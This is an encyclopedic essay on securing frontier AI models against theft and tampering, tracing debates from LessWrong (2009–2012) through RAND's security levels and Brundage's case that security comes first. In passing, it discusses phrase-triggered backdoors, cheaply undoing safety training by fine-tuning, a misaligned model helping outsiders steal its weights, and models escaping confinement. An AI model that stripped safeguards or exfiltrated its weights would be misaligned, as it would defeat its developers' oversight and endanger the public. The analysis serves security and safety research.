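# Protecting advanced AI systems against theft and misuse as a precondition for safe development

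## What is being protected, from whom, and how protection is graded

AI security is the protection of AI systems against theft, tampering and unauthorised use, whether by individuals, criminal groups or states. It matters most for frontier models, which are at least as capable as the best other models of their time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build most of these models at great expense. People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have long disagreed about how much priority to give security. Some hold that a developer cannot safely build a powerful system until it can stop others from stealing, altering or abusing that system. Others think the harder and more urgent problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. The disagreement depends a good deal on what there is to steal, who might try to steal it,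 and how anyone could tell whether a defence is good enough.

### What a developer holds

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they embody everything the developer has spent on computing power, data and years of refinement. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated that running a finished model of that generation cost less than a cent per word. The choice was also practical, since a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes them hard to move unnoticed, and few employees need to read them directly.

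Algorithmic insights are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Past examples include the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements of this kind halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. An insight may be in code, a slide deck or a researcher's memory, and a short conversation can be enough to pass it on.

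Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. A thief who steals an insight must still build a model, but with the necessary computers, data and engineers can apply the insight to successive generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rate some insights as strategically more valuable than any single model.

A developer also holds code, which records many of the insights, and training data. RAND considered the data a poor candidate for secrecy, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from dealers who also sell to others. Someone altering the data is a more serious worry than someone copying it. The last thing to protect is access to the running model. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers while the weights stay in the developer's data centre. An account can still be useful to someone who wants help with a cyberattack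 or wants to train a rival model on the answers, a practice called distillation.

### Secrecy, tampering and outages

Information security specialists group their aims under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this scheme to AI. Confidentiality means keeping sensitive information from unauthorised people, and the standard breach is the theft of model weights. Integrity means that nobody has secretly altered the model, its data or the systems that train and run it. An attacker can breach integrity by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour such as writing insecure code that is triggered by a particular phrase. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and an attacker can disrupt it by flooding a data centre with traffic until the centre stops responding.

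Banerjee and Aarne think the market gives companies enough incentive to maintain availability, because outages cost money immediately. RAND's framework covers confidentiality, although companies have not finished implementing it. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity, neither a map of the threats nor a set of graded defences. A developer could in principle guard its weights very well and still serve customers a model that someone had tampered with during training.

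Safety, as distinct from all of these, concerns serious harm from the system itself, through its errors or through aims its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes four kinds of risk by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, and misalignment is when the system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. The other two are mistakes, where nobody intends harm, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single party at fault.

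The plan against misuse has two parts, which people often confuse. Security measures stop a bad actor from stealing the model. To stop the same person from getting dangerous help through the ordinary product, the developer uses deployment measures, which include training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests and restricting some abilities to vetted customers. Success at one does little for the other, so a company with very secure data centres may still sell a model that gives dangerous help to a malicious customer.

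Security and safety overlap more than their definitions suggest. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious outsider to help steal its own weights. They also propose treating a possibly misaligned model as an untrusted insider, the term for a person with legitimate access who steals, leaks or sabotages. Some of the access controls and monitoring that a company installs against spies would then also protect against the model.

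### Why a stolen model is worse than an abused account

A developer can log a customer's requests, block some of the answers and close the account, but it cannot do this to a thief who runs the model on other machines. According to RAND, such a thief needs only the weights, the computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and the thief might be able to work it out from the weights anyway.

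Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, are separate programs around the model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the model, and a little more training can remove them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone may download, for less than $200 of computing, and that Yang and colleagues did similar damage with about a hundred training examples. These are old and fairly small models, and retraining a frontier model of late 2026 would cost more, though presumably not enough to deter anyone who could afford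 to run it. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes were still enough to undo safety training.

That last paper also uses the finding to argue that keeping the weights secret does not by itself prevent misuse. Many companies let customers retrain a closed model through a paid service, and researchers have used such services to remove safeguards from models including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The objection is fair but limited, because a company can inspect the training examples that customers submit, or withdraw the service, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. The thief can also pass the copy on, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists the redistribution of an unconstrained model at scale among the main dangers of theft.

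How much harm a theft adds depends on what people can already get for free. According to the Singapore Consensus, open-weight models, which anyone may download, trail the frontier by only several months. The extra danger of a stolen model comes from what it can do that open models cannot, and that advantage is short-lived if open developers keep pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, however, that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies to release their models with some care.

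Few such thefts are publicly documented. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are consistent if a leak by someone who received a copy legitimately does not count as theft. Neither is strong evidence that states have not stolen models, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

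### RAND's two scales

RAND's 2024 study provided a common way to discuss how well a developer protects its model weights. The researchers interviewed 32 people: six government information security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two experts on insider threats. They also reviewed academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press accounts.

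From this material they built a scale of attackers' operational capacity, numbered OC1 to OC5. They then listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, and the experts rated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), revising the ratings over several rounds and at in-person workshops. The ratings determined the security level at which each defence was required. For example, if an attack was judged infeasible for criminals but feasible for an intelligence service, scoring 1 for the first three classes and more than 1 for the fourth, the defence against it became a requirement at the fourth security level. Eight of the 38 attacks were threats of this kind, which only states pose. The researchers adjusted the resulting lists by judgement, partly because a serious defence needs several layers in case one fails.

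The two scales match step for step. Each security level (SL) describes a system that should withstand the attacker of the same number.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | What a system at the matching security level should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely thwart amateur attempts |
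| OC2 / SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely thwart most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3 / SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders |
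| OC4 / SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies, in their routine work | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with the help of a state | Likely thwart most standard operations of such institutions |
| OC5 / SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Plausibly thwart most of these top-priority operations |

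The attacker's budget grows unevenly between levels, tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The phrase "secure against states" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean SL4, which should stop operations of the kind that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 times a year, or SL5, which should stop the few on which such a power would spend up to a billion dollars. RAND is also more cautious about SL5. It says that systems at the first four levels "can likely" thwart their attackers, but treats that claim as merely plausible for SL5.

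Nobody has measured how often attacks succeed at each security level. RAND wrote that its benchmarks represent "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and the feasibility ratings behind them are rough midpoints of expert opinion. The ratings estimate how likely a single operation is to get closer to the weights of an average technology company with only basic protection, not how often a company at SL3 or SL4 would lose its weights. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of theft. If a defence stopped 95 per cent of attacks and each attack were independent, 20 attacks would still have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.

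The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company's level is therefore a useful summary of the protections it has installed, but much weaker evidence of how they would hold up against a determined attempt by a major state.

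RAND deliberately limited its study to the theft, copying and imitation of weights, and to measures that developers themselves can take. It left out the secrecy of code and training data, the integrity of the model, misuse by paying customers, and the response to a theft. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues filled one of these gaps with a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5, and renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them. A company might reasonably be at level four for its weights and level two for its insights. Most people still quote a single number, usually without saying what it covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, published on 4 December 2026, put both companies at or just below level three of five.

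### What "first" can mean

People who say that security must come first may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The mildest claim is that protection takes years to build, so work on it should start early. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. It estimated that the missing measures might take around five years to develop and install, and advised starting soon. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tell companies that may one day need the highest levels of security to plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks. Someone who thinks alignment matters far more can accept all this, because the reason for starting early is how long the work takes, not how important it is.

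To claim that security is the most important use of resources is to claim that the next million dollars, or the next able engineer, would do more good there than in alignment or anything else. Defending that claim requires estimating how likely theft is, how much harm would follow, and how far extra spending would change either. RAND did not attempt these estimates. It wrote that the right level of protection depends on what a model can do, whether those abilities bear on national security, and whether they are already available elsewhere. It also acknowledged a lively debate over whether some models need protection at all.

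The strictest claim is that safety work, however good, fails without security. Harjas (2026) argues this in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a post of 6 December. American companies justify their haste by the need to stay ahead of China, and their lead is supposed to give them time for careful safety work. If Chinese hackers stole an AI system that could do AI research better than people, the companies would lose both the lead and the time. Harjas concludes that it makes no sense for the United States to let its companies push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. This conclusion also says that security must come first in time, but the argument depends on security being necessary for safety. It would fail if safety work could still succeed after a developer's weights were stolen, or if the lead was never going to provide time for that work.

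A condition of this kind must also specify a security level, because the level greatly changes what it requires. At SL3, which does not cover state attackers, it requires strict but recognisable corporate security. At SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024, it means halting frontier development, possibly for years.

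## The early debate: security work or Friendly AI, 2009 to 2022

In November 2009 readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, put questions to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and had argued for years that a machine much cleverer than people would be disastrous unless its makers gave it the right aims. A system with the right aims was then called a "Friendly AI"; people now speak of alignment. The thread drew over 650 comments, according to *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. One questioner asked what the institute was doing to prevent the theft of a nearly finished artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the mental work that people do. An intelligence agency might steal the code before the team had made it Friendly, and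 start its own copy first.

Several replies were dismissive. One said that fear of stolen ideas was typical of cranks and that abstract ideas are seldom stolen. It gave the example of Apple and Microsoft, which took things from Xerox that Xerox had neglected for years, not things it was racing to finish. Another reader doubted that governments would notice, arguing that physicists would have published the idea of a nuclear chain reaction like any other result if Leo Szilard had not seen the danger and arranged for the military to classify his patent. The questioner answered that nobody could consistently call AGI the most powerful technology in the world and also expect every powerful organisation to ignore it, and that it made sense to think about security as soon as possible because estimates of AGI's arrival ranged from five years to a hundred.

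One sceptic argued from the history of science that breakthroughs rarely attract attention just before they happen, and that building AGI was entirely a scientific problem. The sceptic thought theft was likelier for a project such as copying a human brain into a computer, which would need a huge engineering effort after the science was done. Frontier AI has turned out to resemble the brain-copying project, because training a model is a huge engineering effort and companies announce the results to the world.

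Another objection has held up better. An agency that understood AGI well enough to steal it but not well enough to fear it would presumably already have a larger and less careful project of its own, so the theft would hardly matter. The harm from stealing a model still depends on how soon the thief could have built one.

### Szabo's proposal and Dai's change of mind

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had designed an early form of digital money, thought that people worried about AI were asking the wrong questions. He considered "AGI" and its "goals" anthropomorphic and hopelessly vague. He thought the only useful questions were about computer security, particularly the security of property rights.

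Szabo took cryptography as his model. In a symmetric-key cipher, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts a message, and the cipher's strength comes from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try but adds almost no work for the defender. Intelligence does not help a codebreaker who can only guess. Szabo reasoned that if engineers could protect computers against malicious software as well as ciphers protect messages, a program's intelligence and goals would not matter.

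The argument depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. As one LessWrong reader pointed out, a better algorithm could invert a function that now looks safe. The second, which is more doubtful, is that someone can extend the strength of a cipher to a whole computer, including its operating system, network connections and users.

Wei Dai, who had independently developed ideas about digital money much like Szabo's, had also once seen security as the best way to a good future with advanced AI. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Dai (2012) recalled starting Crypto++, a free cryptography library, shortly after reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He hoped that better security would help people withstand something like the Blight, the novel's malign superintelligence. He later changed his mind, partly because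 of the economics of security and partly because of what "security" turned out to mean.

Dai thought that the economics of security favoured attackers in every field except cryptography. Szabo had cited a 2004 report on virus-safe computing for Windows XP, yet eight years later malicious software could still easily infect the newest operating systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which are meant to make other systems secure, had contained flaws that let attackers in. Dai saw no hope of people defending their property through computer security against minds better than their own. He suggested thinking of Friendly AI as an offensive approach to security, in which people who cannot defend themselves build the strongest agent in the world and make sure it is on their side.

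Dai's evidence was good for judging whether ordinary computers could withstand a superintelligence, but it is weaker for judging whether an AI company could protect one very valuable file. Windows has to run almost any program for hundreds of millions of people who tolerate little inconvenience. A company can keep its file on a few machines that run very little software, and can require its staff to accept a great deal of inconvenience.

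His other reason was more philosophical. Suppose a hostile AI sends someone in an impregnable fortress an argument that is wrong but so convincing that they abandon their own goals for the AI's. Are their property rights still secure? Or suppose the AI does this to a robot servant, which then subtly serves the AI while still believing that it serves its owner. Dai could not see how to define "subverted" or "secure" in such cases without referring to goals, so solving security in full generality looked to him "essentially equivalent to solving Friendliness".

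### Law and the control of armies

Szabo replied in the comments and partly conceded the point. He now considered computer security one of the two most important things to study, along with law. He argued that law was already an offensive approach to security, if Dai wanted one. Millions of clever people had worked on it for more than a thousand years and had tested it every day on real agents with conflicting values. Szabo thought no philosophy invented from scratch could compete.

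A lawyer in the thread called this misleading. The lawyer argued that law is a set of rules about when to use force, and that it takes effect through individuals such as police officers, who care little about the abstract principles Szabo admired. The lawyer also compared legislators to backdoors in a computer system, because in the United States Congress can make almost any judge-made rule irrelevant by passing a statute.

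Another commenter agreed that contracts and property rights help to create wealth, but pointed out that law restrains the weak more easily than the strong. Financial firms often outmanoeuvre their regulators, and courts depend on the loyalty of the police and the army. Civilian control of the armed forces therefore seemed to the commenter a closer parallel to controlling powerful AI. Developed countries now have far fewer coups, but the commenter attributed this more to changes in ideology and technology than to law.

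If that is right, the example helps Dai more than Szabo. An army whose soldiers obey because they share their society's beliefs is controlled through its goals, which is how the advocates of Friendly AI wanted to control machines. The same commenter granted that if people could easily enforce laws on AGI systems, the situation would be fairly tractable even if the systems had alien aims. But something other than the law has to make a powerful system comply, and the candidates were the two that the thread had started with.

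Dai also challenged the complaint about vagueness. Even after decades of work by hundreds of researchers, cryptographers have several competing formal definitions of "secure", and attackers still break some schemes that satisfy a definition, in ways the designers did not foresee. Dai asked why "AGI goals" should be hopelessly vague when "cryptographic security" in 1980 was not. Szabo never really answered. Much of the thread was about whether history had produced millions of highly intelligent lawyers, and Szabo left it, complaining that people were reading him carelessly.

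The two also disagreed about the prospects for AGI. Szabo expected specialised programs to outperform general ones at every task. When Dai asked how likely it was that AGI would come before specialised programs had filled all its economic niches, he said that, on the evidence, the probability was indistinguishable from an arbitrarily low one. Someone who thinks AGI will probably never matter has no reason to study its goals, so ordinary computer security is the sensible thing to work on. General-purpose models have since taken over a great deal of work that Szabo expected specialised software to do. This removed much of the support for his case for security over alignment, though his admiration for cryptography did not depend on the forecast.

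### Where the equivalence holds

Dai's argument depends on his definition of security, under which a person's possessions, servants and own judgement must all continue to serve that person's purposes. A much cleverer adversary can attack the purposes directly. Telling such an attack apart from an honest change of mind requires some account of what a person's goals are and which changes to them are legitimate. The builders of a Friendly AI need the same account.

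I see no easy way around this conclusion when the aim is to protect everything people value against a superior mind. "Equivalent" is a little strong, though, because the builders of a Friendly AI must also get a machine to adopt the goals they have described. One commenter found a premise that some people would reject. People who regard their future values as no worse than their present ones have little reason to guard against a change, and they can treat security as the protection of whatever they may come to want.

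Protecting a model's weights from theft is a much smaller task than building Friendly AI, because it doesn't require deciding which goals are right. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) quotes the definition of information security used by NIST, the American standards agency, which is about protecting information from unauthorised access, use, disclosure and alteration. Once someone has listed the people who may read the weights and the machines that may hold them, whether a theft has occurred is a factual question of whether a copy has left those machines.

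An adversary could still persuade a guard, as in Dai's story of the fortress, but a company can require approval from several people. After Edward Snowden leaked American intelligence files in 2013, the agencies began to require two people to open sensitive files together, according to *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a LessWrong post from the period. A company that fears four traitors can require five approvals without knowing what makes anyone a traitor. The rule fails against an adversary that can persuade everyone, which is a reasonable fear about a superintelligence but hardly about a foreign spy service.

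Alignment becomes relevant again when a developer must decide whether someone has subverted the model itself. Engineers who have a trusted copy can compare the two bit by bit without considering the model's goals. If the tampering happened during training, however, there may be no clean copy. The engineers then have to ask whether the model is pursuing the aims its developers intended, which is the alignment problem. Dai made nearly the same distinction later in the thread. He thought a Friendly AI could find and fix "low level" weaknesses, such as bugs in its processor design or network software, but that "high level" ones were hard to distinguish from failures of Friendliness.

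Szabo had offered a partial solution based on postconditions, which programmers sometimes write to state what must be true when a program finishes, for example that a list is now in alphabetical order. He imagined computers always checking postconditions, and other software ignoring the output of any program that had violated one. This would catch a subverted program whenever people could define a correct result in advance. It would not help with Dai's robot servant, because nobody knows how to write "still serves my interests" as a postcondition.

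A developer can therefore protect its weights against theft without first solving alignment, but it cannot always be sure of their integrity. Security can come before alignment much more easily if "security" means preventing theft.

### From defending the world to guarding the laboratory

Dai and Szabo argued about how people could defend themselves against AI. Ten years later, most advocates of security work in this debate wanted to protect AI projects from human attackers. The change was gradual, and both ideas were already present in 2012.

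One commenter on Dai's post proposed improving the "box" in which researchers might confine an AI of uncertain ability, starting with terminals, the text windows through which people would probably talk to it. Programmers had written most of these in languages prone to security flaws. The commenter also wanted ready-made traps, such as fake network connections that would sound an alarm if the AI tried to use them. Another reader was more worried about outsiders, and wrote that a Friendly AI is "only friendly until a human figures out how to abuse it". The same reader feared that the AI's builders, expecting hackers and kidnappers, might give themselves a secret way to control the system, use it first for self-defence and then more freely, and end up as everyone else's jailers.

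More immediately, secrecy slowed work down. The post about Snowden treated this as a benefit when the secretive project was dangerous, since managers who fear leaks impose cumbersome rules and turn away good candidates. It also described a split among people trying to build AGI. Ben Goertzel ran his OpenCog project in the open to speed up anyone willing to expose their work to scrutiny, even if unsafe and secretive groups benefited too. Yudkowsky wanted MIRI to keep its design ideas secret so that an unsafe project could not use them.

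By 2016 the debate included staffing. In May of that year Open Philanthropy (2016), a funder of research on large-scale risks, took notes on a conversation with the technologists Peter Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula. The notes suggest that effective counter-espionage may require hiring former intelligence officers whose loyalty a firm can count on, and that this is difficult for a firm with no ties to a state.

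In 2017 Yudkowsky published two dialogues on the "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. A reader objected that it was naive to build a Friendly AI and expect it to stay friendly, because hostile people would copy it and alter the friendly part. The reader preferred to make critical systems simple enough for mathematicians to prove them secure against an attacker of any intelligence. Szabo had hoped for the same thing, and the reader added theft by humans to the reasons for it.

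The replies conceded that any reasonable plan for AGI needed strong protection against leaks, but disputed how much that would achieve. They argued that other groups could discover the same techniques, and that this was at least as likely to spread AGI as theft was. Preventing leaks was the "relatively easy, though still very important" part of a larger problem, and solving one part alone would do little good. Another reply was that an AGI has no separate friendly part, just as an operating system has no separate secure part.

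Experience so far favours the objector on that last point. Researchers have since cheaply stripped the safety training from open-weight models, so at least one kind of friendliness, the trained refusal, can be removed while the model still works. A more deeply aligned system might resist this, but nobody has shown how to build one. The point about independent discovery has held up better, and it limits how much guarding can achieve.

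### Security as a condition of success

In 2017, MIRI included security among the requirements of a larger plan. Its leaders reasoned backwards from a good long-term future and concluded that some project would first have to end the period of acute danger, probably by using an AGI with only the abilities needed for that job. The project would have to be "operationally adequate", with strong operational secrecy, research closed to outsiders, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, sufficient resources and a heavy emphasis on alignment. It would also need a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety measures. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions.

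*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) set out such requirements at greater length. Yudkowsky drafted the essay in 2017, and MIRI published it almost unedited on 30 May 2022, after staff had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they liked. In the discussion below the essay, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that trying to solve alignment directly was still the most useful thing the world could be doing, even though Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares felt their own attempts had failed. MIRI thus treated security as necessary, but not as the best use of an additional researcher's time. Bensinger complained that few people were trying to solve alignment at all, and that nearly all of those working on it full-time relied on unrealistically optimistic assumptions.

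Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018, without success, when Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) drew on their experience there to write *Information security careers for GCR reduction*. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.) They expected states and others to attack leading AI projects with growing skill, and saw two dangers. A malicious or careless thief might be the first to deploy a very powerful system. The threat of theft could also make a race between developers more frantic and leave too little time for alignment research and testing.

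In a footnote, Zabel and Muehlhauser add another mechanism, which ties security most closely to safety. They suggest that even a developer far ahead of its rivals would probably be more willing to carry out long safety checks if it were confident that nobody would steal the technology in the meantime. This is a plausible claim about how executives think, but they give no evidence for it beyond saying that people who have studied AI strategy commonly see theft as a danger of this sort. Their estimates of the need were also modest. They guessed that there was demand for about three to 15 such specialists at the time and thought that demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years.

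In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) worried that very many people could build dangerous AGI before anyone could build a safe version. This concerned her more than a single well-placed thief. She thought it was more likely if safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, if individuals can get a lot of computing power, and if organisations cannot keep software secret for long. Secrets might get out because security is bad or because someone extorts information from researchers. She also suspected that companies would stay open about their research to recruit machine-learning researchers, who like to publish. The high cost of training frontier models has so far made it less plausible that individuals will build AGI, but it is a smaller barrier for organisations that can pay for the computers and lack only the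 know-how.

In a May 2022 post, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance, argued that safe paths to aligned AGI would require "extraordinary" effort on information security, for three main reasons. First, modern AI systems have a very large attack surface, meaning the places where an intruder might get in. The Linux kernel alone has over 20 million lines of code, and the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some need for access. Second, most attempts to secure projects this complex have failed, even when the stakes were as high as in the Manhattan Project. Third, the likely attackers include states, which are among the most capable hackers in the world.

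They supported this with cases at both ends of the scale. Pegasus, a tool that the Israeli firm NSO sold to governments for millions of dollars, could take over an iPhone without its owner touching anything. In 2020, attackers who were probably teenagers tricked Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Early signs suggested that teenagers had also stolen data from the chipmaker Nvidia. Ladish and Heim expected attackers to also target AI companies' suppliers and even people who study AI policy.

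The list of famous breaches shows that valuable companies had neglected cheap precautions, and Ladish and Heim said that better practice could have stopped the Twitter and Nvidia attacks or made them much more expensive. But the list cannot show how often good security works, because successful defences seldom make the news. The Manhattan Project is a more awkward example for them. Soviet spies penetrated it, but the United States still had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union, so a project can suffer a serious theft and keep some of its lead.

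They also saw a use for security specialists in alignment research, which recalls Dai's equivalence. They thought alignment researchers needed the security mindset because an AGI would search for weaknesses as an intelligent attacker does. Their example was a tool that detects when a model says something it internally represents as false. A developer might use the tool's output to train the model to be truthful, without considering that the model could learn to evade the tool instead.

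A month later, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nova DasSarma of Anthropic described one task that involved both strands of the old debate. Developers would need to confine very capable models during testing, to keep the models from escaping and criminals from breaking in. She thought the best existing methods were nowhere near good enough. Models at the time could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train but might fill only a few gigabytes, and companies had to keep them on internet-connected servers. Today's frontier models are much larger and therefore less portable.

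In 2022, no one knew whether even an extraordinary effort would succeed. One commenter on Ladish and Heim's post thought it impossible for an ordinary small or medium-sized technology company. The commenter wrote that the idea that AGI development could be secured was best seen as an untested hypothesis, and worth testing soon, because many alignment strategies would be ruled out if it proved false. In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish still thought that companies could solve the problem, but said that they had not yet done so.

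## The case that security must come first

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published *Why Security Comes First* shortly before the US administration changed in January 2025. He called preventing theft and tampering the highest priority in AI policy, and more urgent than safety. He used "security" to mean only that nobody can steal or tamper with an AI system, and "safety" to mean the absence of accidents, and he admitted that these definitions were a simplification. His ranking doesn't cover deliberate misuse by a paying customer, which is neither theft nor an accident.

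Other advocates add that theft takes away the time a developer needs for safety work, and that nobody can check how countries use a model once copies have spread. Some of these arguments show only that security work should start early, while others, if sound, make security necessary for safety.

### Slow work has to start early

Brundage starts by noting that AI models are advancing faster than their security. RAND's experts had estimated that protection against state attackers was years away, while models improve a great deal within a single year. Brundage hoped the experts were too pessimistic, like those who expected in 2020 that COVID vaccines would take many years, but he admitted that he had no very solid basis for this hope. Security still lagged in December 2026, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

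Security and alignment are both behind, but Brundage treats security as more urgent because the work takes longer. Many parts of it are physical, and building secure chips and data centres takes longer than the interval between model generations, as does arranging security clearances. For example, if a secure data centre takes three years to build and a new generation of models appears every six months, a centre started today will be ready for the sixth generation from now. Safety research consists more of software and ideas, which Brundage considers easier to speed up, and a developer with a reasonably safe model can use it to design a better training process for its successor.

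Others expect similar delays. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national effort to build superintelligence would require, warns that security "can't be bolted on later", because nobody can redesign chips overnight and essential infrastructure takes years. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, aims to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years, according to *Security*, a talk by one of its leaders for the research organisation FAR.AI. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, thinks reaching SL5 would take at least a couple of years unless someone spent a prohibitive amount, though this is an impression from conversations with security specialists. The project wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 quickly when their models warrant it, rather than run at SL5 now, and to concentrate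 for now on the work that AI will not accelerate much.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned against starting security work late. A developer on the verge of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would then have to either press on and let China steal the result or wait for the security work to finish and perhaps lose its lead. He also expected a late start to slow research more in the end, because companies would have to impose extreme measures all at once instead of step by step.

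These are good reasons to start early, but they do not show that security matters more. The weakest premise is that safety research can wait for help from AI. Brundage allows for this help only if the existing model is "safe-ish", and a developer that has put off alignment research may be unable to tell whether its model is.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4 would do little for China, but that algorithmic insights needed the strictest protection years before weights did, because companies were already working out the methods that later models would depend on. He estimated that these secrets could easily be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, and predicted that American companies would leak the key ones to China within 12 to 24 months. His main remedies were to vet, separate and closely monitor the few dozen people who need the details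 of each breakthrough, and to improve ordinary information security. A company can do much of this without waiting for new chips or buildings, so some of the most urgent security work was also among the quickest to do.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Brundage's next argument would hold even if security were quick to build. "You can't govern a technology if it won't sit in one place," he writes. Governing a model means deciding who may use it and on what terms, and being able to change those terms later. A government can do this while the weights are in a few companies' data centres, because it knows whom to inspect, license or fine. After a theft, it may not know who has a copy. Brundage points out that good safety practices can require a lot of care and discussion, and that such discussion is impossible with people nobody can identify. Tampering is a problem even if the weights are never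 stolen, since a developer cannot make a system controllable while strangers are poisoning its training data.

Aschenbrenner also applies the argument to threats from the model itself. He calls security the first line of defence against a misaligned system and thinks developers should first build and test a superintelligence on computers with no connection to outside networks.

Brundage accepts that giving everyone access to a technology is sometimes good, and objects only to losing the choice of whether to do so. This is the most persuasive part of his argument, because a developer that guards its weights too closely can still publish them later, but one whose weights are stolen cannot get them back.

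If this is right, security is necessary for governing AI, but it is necessary for safety only where safety depends on controlling every copy. The clearest case is a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, since a single malicious user would be enough to cause the harm. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from errors in a company's own product, because a government can still make the company fix them after a theft. It is also weaker for a model whose abilities open-weight models will soon match.

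### Who pays for a theft

A company with lax security may never discover that someone has stolen its model, and if it does, the public may not hear of it. Much of the harm from a theft falls on other people, perhaps a whole country, while the company has to pay for guards and special hardware and accept slower research. Brundage therefore expects companies to spend too little on security until governments, civil society or the public put strong pressure on them.

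Competition also discourages companies from adopting strict security, a problem Aschenbrenner calls a tragedy of the commons. Suppose that strict security slows research by 10 per cent. A company that adopts it alone falls behind its American rivals. If they all adopt it, their ranking does not change, and American research continues at 90 per cent of its former speed. Aschenbrenner considers that far better for the country than working at full speed and having China steal everything. Brundage wanted a coordinated effort so that no company would put itself at a disadvantage by moving first. *America's Superintelligence Project* identifies a similar problem on a national scale, where investment in security is hard to justify while people ignore the military uses of superintelligence.

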